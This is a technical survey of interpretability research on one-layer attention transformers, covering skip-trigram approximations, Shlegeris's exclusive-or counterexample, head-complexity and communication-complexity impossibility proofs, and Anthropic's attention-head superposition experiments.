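Whether an entry is a bug therefore depends on the text it is judged against. Counts from the training data would make the judgement less subjective, and researchers could ignore errors that the direct path or other heads correct. But a description limited to common combinations might fail on unusual inputs, where an otherwise harmless entry could matter. This is part of a wider dispute about whether researchers can understand a model's weights without looking at its data.

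Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much these errors raise the loss. A single error probably raises it very little. If "keep … in" occurred once in 10,000 tokens, removing the offset error from the earlier example would lower the average loss by less than one millionth. The total effect could still be substantial, because the tables contain an enormous number of such combinations.

They also left open whether the errors persist in larger models, but guessed that some do and that other effects partly hide them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list of research projects, suggests studying whether adding an MLP layer to a one-layer model fixes its skip-trigram bugs, and how larger models fix the bugs of smaller ones. Neither question seems to have a published answer.

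An MLP layer could in principle fix these errors, and the component for "swim" that Pearce and his co-authors found may do something similar. But such corrections may be hard to learn in training. When Dana and colleagues compared models with equal numbers of parameters, the attention-only models memorised more pairs than models with one head and an MLP layer. They attribute this to MLP layers being harder to train.

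## Proofs that one attention layer is more than a set of skip-trigrams

A more basic objection to the skip-trigram reading than these bugs is that the softmax lets one earlier token change how much another matters. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made this objection in 2023 and credited Tao Lin and Ryan Greenblatt with pointing out the problem. He described a small task that a one-layer attention-only transformer can solve but an ensemble of skip-trigrams can't.

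### Four strings

The task consists of the four strings ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model reads the first three letters and predicts the fourth. The answer follows an exclusive-or (XOR) rule. It is T if either the first letter is A or the second is D, but not both, and F otherwise.

The current token is always Q, so T and F are equally likely under bigram statistics. Knowing one earlier letter doesn't help either, because each of A, B, C and D precedes T once and F once.

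An ensemble of skip-trigrams adds up one contribution for each earlier token. Shlegeris lets a contribution depend on the token's position as well, which makes the ensemble more flexible. Let w(A) be the amount that A adds to the logit of T minus the logit of F, and likewise for the other letters, and let w₀ be the contribution of Q. To get all four strings right, the ensemble needs

w₀ + w(A) + w(C) > 0

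w₀ + w(B) + w(D) > 0

w₀ + w(A) + w(D) < 0

w₀ + w(B) + w(C) < 0

The first two left-hand sides add up to 2w₀ + w(A) + w(B) + w(C) + w(D), and so do the last two. This total can't be both positive and negative, so no ensemble works. Geometrically, if the first letter sets a point's horizontal position and the second its vertical position, the four strings form the corners of a square. The two T strings lie at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the two F strings.

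The ensemble can't do better than guessing. For each string, let m be the correct letter's logit minus the wrong letter's. The four values of m always sum to zero. If only T and F can come next, the loss on a string is log(1 + e^(−m)). This function is convex, so its average over the four strings is at least its value at m = 0, which is log 2, or about 0.69. A model that gives both letters a probability of one half has the same loss.

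### How two heads solve the task

Shlegeris solved the task by hand with two heads. The table lists each head's attention scores from Q and the effect of attending to each token.

| Token attended to | Head 1: score | Head 1: effect | Head 2: score | Head 2: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | none | 100,000 | none |
| B | 100,000 | none | −100,000 | none |
| C | 0 | raises T | 0 | raises F |
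| D | 0 | raises F | 0 | raises T |
| Q | −100,000 | none | −100,000 | none |

Softmax gives nearly all the attention to the token with the highest score. If the string starts with A, head 1 attends to the second letter and raises the correct answer, while head 2 attends to A and adds nothing. If it starts with B, the heads swap roles:

| Context | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 raises | Head 2 attends to | Head 2 raises |
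|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | C | T | A | nothing |
| ADQ | D | F | A | nothing |
| BCQ | B | nothing | C | F |
| BDQ | B | nothing | D | T |

Less extreme scores also work. With scores of 10 and −10 and effects of 5 on the logits, head 1 gives C a weight of 0.9999 in ACQ, and the model gives T a probability of 0.993. Shlegeris thinks gradient descent would probably learn such a solution easily.

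The solution works because attention weights sum to 1, so attending more to B means attending less to C. In head 1, the OV row for B is all zeros, so B is not the source of any skip-trigram, but its presence determines whether "C … Q T" has any effect. Adding up the two heads' skip-trigrams would wrongly suggest that the model can only guess. Head 1 raises T after C, head 2 raises F after C by the same amount, and both have the same QK entry for C, so the two effects cancel. The effects for D cancel too.

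### Each head as a ratio

In October 2026, Viswanathan and colleagues published an exact formula for this kind of interaction. Their model reads n bits, x₁ to x_n, followed by a fixed query token, and makes a yes-or-no prediction there. The score that decides between the two answers, such as the difference between two logits, always has the form

S(x) = c + Σ_h N_h(x) / D_h(x)

For each head h, N_h and D_h are linear functions of the bits, possibly with a constant term, and D_h is always positive. The constant c includes the direct path's contribution.

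The derivation takes a few lines. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 adds the same vector to its embedding at every position. The query never changes, so a head's attention score for position i and the effect of attending there are both linear in the bit:

score_i = κ_i + a x_i

effect_i = m_i + β x_i

Softmax exponentiates the score. Since x_i can only be 0 or 1, the result is still linear:

exp(score_i) = exp(κ_i) [1 + (e^a − 1) x_i]

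Multiplying this by the effect produces a term with x_i², but x_i² equals x_i because x_i is a bit, so the product is linear too. Summing these products over all positions gives N, and summing the exponentials gives D. The query token adds a constant to each.

Viswanathan and colleagues also proved the converse, that any sum of H such ratios corresponds to a model with H heads, provided the model is wide enough and the ratios satisfy a condition on the signs of their coefficients. The sign condition arises because a bit has the same effect on attention scores at every position. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) uses the same kind of ratio but gives each combination of token and position its own embedding, which removes the sign condition.

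Their version covers Shlegeris's task. Let x₁ be 1 if the first letter is B and x₂ be 1 if the second is D. With scores of 10 and −10 and effects of 5, the logit of T minus the logit of F is approximately

S = 5(1 − 2x₂) / (1 + 22,026 x₁) − 5(1 − 2x₂) / (1 + 22,026 (1 − x₁))

The number 22,026 is e¹⁰. The second letter appears only in the numerators and the first only in the denominators, so the division combines them.

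If a head's attention depends only on position, its softmax denominator is constant and its output is a plain sum of contributions from individual tokens. Such a head is therefore a set of skip-trigrams, at least for texts of a given length. Treating a head as a set of skip-trigrams is less accurate the more its denominator varies between texts.

### Why exclusive-or needs two heads

Suppose the model has a single head. Since D is positive, multiplying by it doesn't change the sign of the score:

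c + N(x)/D(x) > 0 exactly when c D(x) + N(x) > 0

The expression on the right is linear in the bits, so a single head can compute only linear threshold functions, which compare a weighted sum of the bits with a fixed number. It can compute all of them, because dividing the required weighted sum by 1 + x₁ + … + x_n gives a ratio of the right form. With two bits, "and" (x₁ + x₂ > 1.5) and "or" (x₁ + x₂ > 0.5) are linear threshold functions. Exclusive-or isn't, for the same reason that the four inequalities had no solution, so it needs two heads.

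Rajaraman and colleagues reach the same conclusion with an alternating sum. Any linear function F of two bits satisfies

F(0,0) − F(0,1) − F(1,0) + F(1,1) = 0

To compute exclusive-or, F would have to be positive for (0,1) and (1,0) and zero or negative for (0,0) and (1,1), which would make the sum negative. The proof holds for any embedding width and numerical precision, so making a single head larger doesn't help. The argument extends to longer inputs, where each additional bit of parity requires another head.

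Viswanathan and colleagues became interested in the question because of a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition. A linear readout could recover parity only weakly from individual heads, but almost perfectly from all of them together. The one-head theorem gives a structural reason for this. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol derived the theorems in a run of about nine and a half hours, and the team published proofs that the proof checker Lean has verified.

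Their general construction also leads to a solution for exclusive-or that looks nothing like Shlegeris's. Let k be the number of ones among the two bits, and take

S = −13 − 36/(k + 1) + 96/(k + 2)

In both heads, the exponentiated attention score is 1.25 for each 1 and 0.25 for each 0. The query token's exponentiated score is 0.5 in head 1 and 1.5 in head 2, so these scores sum to k + 1 in head 1 and k + 2 in head 2. Attending to a bit does not change S in either head. Full attention to the query token would change S by −72 in head 1 and by +64 in head 2.

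| Ones in the input | Head 1: attention to the query token | Head 1 adds | Head 2: attention to the query token | Head 2 adds | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −36 | 0.75 | 48 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −18 | 0.50 | 32 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.17 | −12 | 0.375 | 24 | −1 |

The score is positive only when exactly one bit is 1. But the OV rows for 0 and 1 are all zeros, so the tables contain no skip-trigrams with an earlier token as the source. The bits influence the prediction only by drawing attention away from the query token.

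Adhikari compares his three-name task to Shlegeris's argument. A trained one-layer model solved the task with two heads but not with one. The task is a weaker example, because an ensemble of skip-trigrams that takes position into account can solve it if names in the first two places raise their own logits and the name in the third place lowers its own.

### What an ensemble can copy from a single head

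Multiplying through by the denominator also works for a whole vocabulary. With one head, the earlier formula for u(c), the logit of output token c after the current token b, has a single denominator, Z = Σ_j exp QK(b, a_j). Multiplying both sides by Z gives

Z u(c) = Σ_j exp QK(b, a_j) [T(b→c) + OV(a_j→c)]

Each term on the right depends only on the current token, the output token and one token in the context, so the right-hand side is an ensemble of skip-trigrams. Because Z is positive and the same for every output token, the ensemble ranks all possible next tokens in the same order as the model. If attention also depends on position, this holds for a fixed text length, and each term also depends on the position of its context token.

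The entries of this ensemble differ from the ones researchers usually look for. Every token in the context contributes to the prediction, even one whose OV row is all zeros. Such a token adds the term exp QK(b, a) T(b→c), so a high attention score gives more weight to the direct path's ordinary bigram prediction.

A two-head model has two different denominators. Multiplying by both produces terms that depend on pairs of earlier tokens, and with H heads the terms depend on up to H earlier tokens. So patterns with two earlier tokens (skip-quadgrams) are enough to copy the top prediction of any two-head model, including the one for the four strings. Shlegeris points out that no fixed pattern length is enough for every one-layer model if the number of heads and the vocabulary can grow without limit.

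The ensemble generally can't copy even a single head's probabilities, because multiplying by Z changes the gaps between logits. Consider head 1 from Shlegeris's solution on its own, again with scores of 10 and −10 and effects of 5:

| Context | Logit of T minus logit of F | Probability of T |
|---|---|---|
| ACQ | 5 | 0.993 |
| ADQ | −5 | 0.007 |
| BCQ | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| BDQ | −0.0002 | 0.50 |

In any ensemble of skip-trigrams, the differences for ACQ and BDQ have the same sum as those for ADQ and BCQ. Here the sums are about 5 and −5, so no ensemble fits the head. The skip-trigrams "C … Q T" and "D … Q F" reproduce the top prediction in all four cases, but not the almost equal scores the head gives T and F after B. This is a serious error for a language model because the training loss depends on probabilities, not just on which token is ranked first.

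### Repeated words

Ensembles and attention also differ when the length of the text varies. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) studied models that assign each token a weight and add up the weights. They proved that a transformer without position information can't match such a model on texts of every length, except in trivial cases such as a constant output. Their proof uses a text that repeats one word. A head averages identical vectors, so its output is the same for one copy as for ten, while an additive model adds the word's weight for each copy. The result also holds for deeper transformers and those with MLP layers.

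Softmax attention can let one token switch off another's effect, but it handles plain addition poorly, so it is not simply a more powerful version of an additive ensemble.

Leemann and colleagues tested this on artificial reviews that averaged 15 words, drawn from a vocabulary of ten. Each word had a fixed weight between −1.5 and 1.5, and the sum of the weights determined the odds of a positive label. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models with position embeddings on this data, then gave them texts that repeated the word "perfect". The output should have risen with every repetition, but it stayed almost constant. Fully connected networks without attention learned the relationship well.

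They propose describing each token with two numbers, an importance s and a value v, in a model they call SLALOM:

F = Σ_i [exp s(t_i) / Σ_j exp s(t_j)] v(t_i)

For one destination token and two possible outputs, SLALOM's formula is the same as that of a single attention head. A token's importance corresponds to an entry in the QK table, and its value to the difference between two entries in the OV table. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but such low importance that other words easily outweighed it. When the researchers removed up to ten random words from a text, SLALOM predicted the resulting change in a classifier's output with up to 70% less error than the best competing method. The classifiers had many layers, so this is evidence that competition between tokens still matters in deeper models, though it doesn't show which heads cause it.

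### Whether the tables are enough

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the QK and OV tables put a one-layer model in a form where "all parameters are contextualized and understandable". Shlegeris disagrees, arguing that a parameter is understandable in this sense only if someone can tell its role without learning more about the other parameters or the data. The score of 0 for C in his two heads does not meet this condition, because its effect depends on the scores for A and B and on which of them occurs in the text.

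He also describes how the problem could arise in a real language model. A head might look for nouns in news articles and suggest related nouns. These suggestions would be unhelpful in a Python file containing the same words, so the head could attend strongly to Python keywords and add nothing when it did. Its largest skip-trigrams would all involve nouns, so a researcher reading them would not discover that the head has no effect in code. Shlegeris doesn't claim that models actually do this, but he objects to ruling it out without evidence. He concludes more broadly that interpretability research should take the data distribution into account from the start because a model's internals are closely tied to it.

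Chris Olah, who led the 2021 project, replied that he thinks of the behaviour as competition between skip-trigrams. He uses "skip-trigram" to mean a pair of entries in the QK and OV tables, where the QK entry indicates how strongly the skip-trigram competes for attention. He compared this to proteins, which tend to bind to one another but can be blocked by proteins that bind more strongly. Olah had known that skip-trigrams compete but hadn't realised that this could produce exclusive-or. He also apologised if the paper's description of the skip-trigram models as "independent" had been misleading, and explained that it meant the heads were independent of one another, not the skip-trigrams within a head.

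The two agree on the mathematics. The tables and the softmax together determine the output exactly, as Olah's reading requires, but a plain sum of skip-trigrams does not. The tables alone can't show the typical effect of a skip-trigram, because that effect depends on the softmax denominator and on which tokens tend to occur together in real text. In a model that reads 2,048 tokens, the denominator can have 2,048 terms.

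Olah agreed that researchers should use data, just as someone reverse-engineering a program benefits from watching it run. But his main concern is whether models will be safe in situations unlike their training data, and he worries that explanations based on a narrow set of inputs will fail there. In the early days of Anthropic, for example, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and found several promising patterns. When he went back to the full range of training text, the explanation no longer held, because the components he had identified were often mainly doing other things.

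The four-string model illustrates his concern. Someone who had studied only the four strings might conclude that head 1 supplies the answer whenever a string starts with A, and so expect T after "ABCQ". But according to the tables, head 1 attends to B and head 2 attends to A, so neither adds anything and the model's output favors no answer. Olah suggested that researchers could combine the two approaches by first describing the whole mechanism and then working out which parts matter for a particular set of inputs.

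### Other things a single layer can do

Neel Nanda, another of the paper's main authors, thought it clear that one-layer models do more than apply skip-trigrams. He offered a quick list of what else he presumed they were doing:

- A head can give nearby tokens more attention than distant ones. This would suit "keep … in mind", where the words usually occur close together. When no suitable token is nearby, the head can attend to the start-of-text marker.
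- One skip-trigram can prevent another from taking effect, as in Shlegeris's example.
- A head can control how much repetition matters. If a token has a score of 10 and the start-of-text marker has 0, a single copy already gets almost all the attention. If the token has 0 and the marker has 5, one copy gets 0.7% and ten copies get 6.3%, so the effect grows almost in proportion to the number of copies.
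- A head can detect the type of text. Tokens such as "return", or a new line followed by tabs, suggest Python code, and attending to them from any position could raise the logits of tokens that are common in code.
- A head can attend to the previous token almost regardless of the current one. This helps after "'t", where it matters whether the word was "can't" or "don't".

Some of these behaviours count against the skip-trigram reading more than others. An ensemble whose entries depend on position can include both a preference for nearby tokens and the use of the previous token. Blocking does not fit into a plain sum, and detecting the type of text fits only partly, since Nanda expects the effect to level off once a few indicative tokens are present. In his third example, a start-of-text marker gives the repeated token something to compete with, which partly avoids the result on repeated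 words, but the head then needs very large OV entries to make up for its small attention weights.

How well skip-trigrams describe models trained on ordinary text is an empirical question, and this exchange offers little evidence on it. Participants in REMIX, a research programme run by Redwood Research, studied the question, and Shlegeris summarised their results by saying that bigrams and skip-trigrams together describe the model "somewhat but not excellently". He gave no figures and had seen no persuasive evidence on whether the approximation is useful for interpretability in practice.

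## Proofs of what one attention layer cannot compute

Softmax lets one attention layer do more than add up skip-trigrams, but the layer still cannot do some simple tasks unless it is very large. The most important of these for language models is the task that induction heads perform.

### The induction task and its two-layer solution

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the task as follows. For each token in a text, the model has to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the same token and output the token that followed it. If there is no earlier occurrence, it outputs a special symbol. At the end of the text "7 K 3 Q 9 K", the correct output is 3.

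Two layers with one head each can do this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 7 | K | 3 | Q | 9 | K |
| Previous token, stored by layer 1 | none | 7 | K | 3 | Q | 9 |

The first-layer head always attends one position back and adds the token there to the residual stream. The second-layer head is the induction head. At position 6 its query is K, which matches the stored previous token at position 3, so the head attends there and raises the logit of the token 3. If K had occurred several times, the head would also need to weight recent positions slightly more.

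*Momentum Attention* (2026) points out that in a one-layer model, the key at position 3 depends only on the token there and its position. The final K token would therefore give position 3 the same attention score if the token at position 2 were Q instead of K.

Sanford and colleagues note that a two-layer solution needs only a constant number of heads and constant width, with numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, includes induction heads among its worked examples. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reports that two layers are also enough to match the last several tokens instead of just one, while an earlier construction for this used three layers.

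### A small layer is too short a message

A single head can't match on the previous token, but many heads together might find another way. Sanford and colleagues proved that this takes a very large layer. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, width m and p bits of precision solves the induction task for texts of length n, then

h × m × p ≥ constant × n

The proof uses a game from communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something together. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing i, and Bob has to name her i-th bit. Her message needs at least k bits. With fewer, there are more possible lists than messages, so two different lists lead to the same message. If i is a position where those two lists differ, Bob gets the bit wrong for one of them.

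A transformer that solves the induction task would let Alice and Bob play this game:

1. They write a text together. Alice's bits take every second position. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the text ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob has the number 3, the text is "0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?". The token after the earlier question mark is Alice's third bit, so the correct output at the end is the bit Bob needs.
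2. Each head's output at the last position is (A + B) / (Z_A + Z_B). A and Z_A are the sums over Alice's tokens in the numerator and denominator of the softmax average, and B and Z_B are the sums over all the others. The last token is always a question mark, so Alice knows the query and can compute A and Z_A on her own.
3. For each head, Alice sends the average A/Z_A, which consists of m numbers, and the single number log Z_A. Rounding errors stay small enough if she uses about three times the model's own precision.
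4. Bob adds his part, works out every head's output and computes the model's prediction.

Alice's message has at most a constant times h × m × p bits. It must have at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits, which gives the theorem.

The argument fails for two layers. After the first layer, the vectors at Alice's positions contain information about Bob's tokens, so she can't compute her sums alone.

One layer needs a size that grows linearly with the length of the text. Sanford and colleagues call this exponentially larger because two layers need only logarithmic size. *Momentum Attention* misstates the theorem by saying that the width must grow exponentially with the length.

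The theorem doesn't prove that Anthropic's one-layer models fail at induction. With 12 heads of width 64 and 32-bit numbers, Alice's sums take up 12 × 65 × 32, or about 25,000 bits. In a text of 2,048 tokens, she controls about 1,000 positions. Even if she could choose each token from a vocabulary of 50,000, her tokens would hold only about 16,000 bits, which is less than the size of the sums. For a model of fixed size, the theorem guarantees failure only on much longer texts.

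*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument to any division of the text between Alice and Bob. It showed that one layer also needs linear size to check whether two strings are equal, or whether brackets with limited nesting depth are balanced. Two layers of logarithmic size are enough for string equality.

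They also found a lookup task that one layer handles easily. Given a text followed by a position number, a one-layer transformer of logarithmic width can output the token at that position. The query in this task contains the target's position, whereas in the induction task the model has to identify the target by its neighbour.

### Looking up one fact through another

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) applied a similar argument to function composition in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*. Their prompts contain facts such as "the mother of John is Helen" and "Helen is a doctor", followed by a question about the profession of John's mother. To answer, the model has to apply the function g (mother of) and then f (profession of).

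Their proof has three participants. Grace knows g, Faye knows f, and Xavier knows the question. Grace may tell Xavier as much as she likes, so he learns that John's mother is Helen. But Faye doesn't know that Helen is the person who matters. To be safe, her message has to describe f completely. With n people and n professions there are nⁿ possible functions, which takes n log₂ n bits. An attention layer with H heads of width d and precision p lets her send only H(d + 1)p bits. If that is less than n log₂ n, the layer must get some questions wrong. When f and g are random, the probability of an error is at least

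R / (3n log₂ n), where R = n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p

For 12 heads of width 64 and 32-bit numbers, errors become unavoidable at about 2,250 people. The error rate is at least 9% for 3,000 people and at least 27% for 10,000. This lower bound never exceeds one third.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that g hardly matters in the proof, because the proof doesn't count the communication that gives Xavier its value. The same reasoning covers a long list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the model has to answer at the last token. That token doesn't contain the name, and a single layer can't move the name there before looking up the fact.

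A model can plausibly avoid the problem by first writing down "Helen". For long chains of functions, however, Peng and colleagues prove that the number of written steps must grow at least as fast as the square root of n/(Hdp).

They also warn that such bounds tend to overestimate what a model can do. The proof allows for the best possible encoding of the facts, while a real head can only pass on a weighted average. Actual layers may therefore fail with far fewer people than the bound requires.

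### Parity and the number of heads

In these results, a wider or more precise layer can make up for having few heads, but this is impossible with parity. The parity of a list of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even, so exclusive-or is parity for two bits. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1, whatever the width or precision.

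As before, the model produces its output at a fixed query token, and each head contributes a ratio N/D with D > 0. Both N and D are sums of terms that each depend on at most one bit.

For k = 1, with a single head and two bits, x and y, the score has the same sign as

N(x, y) = q + u(x) + v(y)

Here q comes from the query token, and u and v come from the two bits. As in the earlier proof for exclusive-or, a head that computed the parity would make this alternating sum positive:

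N(0,1) + N(1,0) − N(0,0) − N(1,1)

But the sum is always zero. The term u(x), for example, cancels because flipping y changes the parity, and therefore the sign in front of the term, but not the term itself. With two heads and three bits, multiplying the score by both denominators gives N₁D₂ + N₂D₁. This expands into products of two terms. Each product depends on at most two of the three bits, so it cancels when a missing bit is flipped. In the same way, k heads give products of k terms, each of which depends on at most k of the k + 1 bits and therefore cancels.

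The proof uses only the values of the individual terms, so it holds for any width and precision. Rajaraman and colleagues also show that if k heads can compute a yes-or-no function, they can do it with vectors of at most 2k + 1 numbers.

To show that k heads are enough for k bits, they give the heads the denominators c + 1, c + 2, up to c + k, where c is the number of ones. They then choose the numerators so that the score changes sign between each count and the next. For three bits, their recipe gives

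S = −1 + 6.5625/(c + 1) − 39.375/(c + 2) + 43.3125/(c + 3)

| Ones in the input | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.56 | −19.69 | 14.44 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 3.28 | −13.13 | 10.83 | −0.016 |
| 2 | 2.19 | −9.84 | 8.66 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 1.64 | −7.88 | 7.22 | −0.016 |

The score is positive when the number of ones is even. For two ones, contributions as large as 9.84 nearly cancel, leaving a score of only 0.006. Larger weights would widen the gaps, but the heads would have to balance just as exactly.

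The alternating sum argument also applies to repeated induction. In this task, the model finds the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, then repeats the lookup with the token it found, for m lookups in total. A single layer needs at least m heads to do this. Ordinary induction has m = 1, which makes this bound trivial, so the nontrivial bound comes from the communication argument.

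### Head complexity beyond parity

The head complexity of a function is the smallest number of heads one attention layer needs to compute it. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that 2ⁿ heads are enough for any yes-or-no function of n bits. Every such function is a weighted sum of products of bits, and their construction uses one head for each product. Exclusive-or, for example, is x + y − 2xy, so the construction uses three heads, one more than necessary. In the head for xy, the query token attends to itself if both bits are 1, but a 0 in either place draws almost all the attention away.

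Almost all yes-or-no functions of n bits need nearly that many heads, on the order of 2ⁿ/n². There are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions, but models with k heads can compute at most about 2^(Ckn²) of them, where C is a constant. For 20 bits, 2ⁿ is about a million and 2ⁿ/n² is about 2,600, while parity needs only 20 heads. The counting argument doesn't identify any of the hard functions, and finding a natural example that needs exponentially many heads is still an open problem.

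Viswanathan and colleagues report that a function's head complexity, the number of heads a one-layer model needs to compute it, is at least its threshold degree. The threshold degree is the smallest degree of a polynomial that is positive exactly where the function is 1. It is 1 for "and" and "or", 2 for exclusive-or and n for the parity of n bits. Multiplying the score of an H-head model by its H positive softmax denominators gives a polynomial of degree at most H with the same sign, so the model can't compute a function whose threshold degree is greater than H.

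They also give an exact rule for symmetric functions, which depend only on how many bits are 1. The head complexity equals the number of times the answer changes as the count of ones rises from 0 to n. For ten bits, this gives:

| Question about the ten bits | Changes in the answer | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| Are at least six of them 1? | 1 | 1 |
| Are exactly five of them 1? | 2 | 2 |
| Is the number of ones divisible by three? | 7 | 7 |
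| Is the number of ones odd? | 10 | 10 |

For other functions, the threshold degree can be lower than the number of heads needed. Viswanathan and colleagues present a ten-bit function with a threshold degree of 2 that needs at least three heads.

GPT-5.6 Sol derived the threshold-degree bound and the symmetric rule, among other Lean-checked theorems, without web access. A separate search with the same model found the ten-bit function, after first producing an example with 128 bits. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, had published the same bound and rule in August for models without position information. Viswanathan and colleagues say they obtained theirs independently. Their version adds that position information doesn't reduce the number of heads a symmetric function needs.

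### What an MLP layer changes

The head counts assume that the model reads the answer linearly from the sum of the heads' outputs, with no MLP layer. With an MLP, a single head can be enough to compute parity. The head attends evenly to all the bits, so its output gives the fraction of ones. A wide enough MLP can then compute parity from this fraction with a zigzag function that rises and falls once each time the number of ones increases by two.

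However, *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) proves a limit for h heads followed by an MLP with a fixed number of layers ℓ, each of width m. To compute parity, h × m^ℓ must grow almost in proportion to the input length n, unless the gap between the scores for odd and even inputs is extremely small.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that no one-layer transformer of fixed size computes parity at every length, even with an MLP. They used average sensitivity, the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. The average sensitivity of parity on n bits is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer, while that of a fixed one-layer transformer is at most √n times a power of log n. Two layers are enough for parity, but the known constructions rely on unrealistic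 features such as position vectors that depend on the total length of the text. They also built a four-layer transformer that computes parity without such features.

The limits on induction and function composition still hold when an MLP follows the attention layer, because Bob and Xavier may apply any function to the heads' outputs in those proofs.

### Exact answers and good guesses

Most of these theorems show only that a layer cannot be right on every possible input. A model that is right 99% of the time still counts as a failure, and the inputs it gets wrong may never occur in ordinary text. Some results do cover average performance, including the error rate for function composition. Hsu also shows that a fixed attention layer with a simple readout can predict the parity of long strings of random bits barely better than chance. But these results are about random functions and random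 bits, which are much less predictable than language.

The impossibility result also depends on the query token being fixed. Hsu and Xu discuss a task in which the model reads two words, the number 1 or 2, and an end marker, and must output the word that the number selects. One head can't do this at the end marker, but the impossibility result no longer holds if the model may answer at the number, because the query then contains the choice. In a language model, the current token varies and often carries useful information.

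One-layer models can also approximate induction by copying. Suppose a story has mentioned Anna Finch and Boris Wolfe, and the current token is "Anna". A copying head that boosts any earlier surname after a first name raises the probabilities of "Finch" and "Wolfe" equally, so each is at most one half and the loss is at least 0.69. An induction head uses the earlier "Anna" to boost only "Finch". If the story has mentioned only one surname, the copying head can do as well as the induction head.

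Copying can greatly lower the loss even on random tokens. Suppose a text consists of 50 different tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, followed by a repeat of one of them, and the model has to predict the token that came after the repeated token's first appearance. Guessing uniformly from the whole vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8. A head that attends evenly to the text and copies what it finds can reduce this to about 3.9, although it still picks the right token about one time in 50. An induction head can bring the loss close to zero. The copying head therefore achieves almost two thirds of the possible improvement, even though it fails at this task by the standard of the theorems.

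## Experiments on one-layer models trained for a single task

Theorems establish which functions a single attention layer can compute, but not which solutions training finds. To study these solutions, researchers have trained one-layer models on artificial tasks with known answers. Several times, their first interpretation of the heads turned out to be wrong or needlessly complicated. In one case, they used their interpretation of the tables to prove that the model works.

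### Many skip-trigrams with one source

A single attention head that boosts "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also boosts "keep … in bay". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan described a task built from conflicts like this. They trained small one-layer transformers on random token sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. These skip-trigrams shared a source but had different destinations and outputs, such as "0 … 1 → 4" and "0 … 2 → 5". The embeddings and unembeddings were trivial, so the models had to learn the task in their attention heads.

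When the data contained more of these skip-trigrams than the model had heads, the model spread each one over at least two heads. Jermyn and his co-authors called this attention head superposition, by analogy with networks that overlap features to store more of them than they have neurons. They warned that studying one head in isolation could be misleading. They had not yet worked out the algorithm, and Anthropic asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

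Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* corrected this reading. Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah studied a simpler model and found that two heads are enough for a large number of such skip-trigrams. They report zero loss, presumably not counting the unavoidable loss from the random parts of the text.

Their solution is easy to reproduce with made-up numbers. Take a vocabulary of ten tokens, 0 to 9, and the skip-trigrams "0 … 1 → 4", "0 … 2 → 5" and "0 … 3 → 6". If 0 has not occurred, every next token is equally likely. Leaving out the direct path, two heads with these tables solve the task:

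| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score from 1, 2 or 3 to itself | 10 | 10 |
| Attention score from 1, 2 or 3 to 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All other attention scores | 0 | 0 |
| OV entries 1→4, 2→5 and 3→6 | 8 | −8 |
| All other OV entries | 0 | 0 |

Head 1 always attends to the current token and predicts as if 0 had occurred. Head 2 cancels that prediction unless a 0 draws its attention away:

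| Context | Head 1 adds | Head 2 attends to | Head 2 adds | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 7 1 | 8 to token 4 | 0 | nothing | 4, with probability 0.997 |
| 0 7 2 | 8 to token 5 | 0 | nothing | 5, with probability 0.997 |
| 8 7 1 | 8 to token 4 | 1 | −8 to token 4 | 0.1 for every token |
| 8 7 2 | 8 to token 5 | 2 | −8 to token 5 | 0.1 for every token |

A fourth destination would need another row in each table but no extra head, if the heads are wide enough. A second source with its own continuations would need one more head like head 2. Head 1 would then raise both continuations after a given destination, and each of the other heads would cancel one of them unless its source was present.

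The OV row for 0 contains only zeros in both heads, so the tables contain no skip-trigrams with 0 as their source, even though the model has learned nothing else. A token affects the prediction by taking attention away from another token, as in the two-head solutions to exclusive-or.

In an ordinary model, the direct path could replace head 1, because head 1 only applies a bigram table. One head would then be enough, but the direct path could no longer simply hold the ordinary bigram statistics.

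Trained models are less tidy than this construction. Conerly and his co-authors found that the two heads divide the skip-trigrams between them. For example, head 1 could make the prediction after 1 and do the cancelling after 2, while head 2 did the reverse. Each head would then appear to perform unrelated functions, although the pair follows one simple rule. Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description of the model.

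### Five attention patterns in two heads

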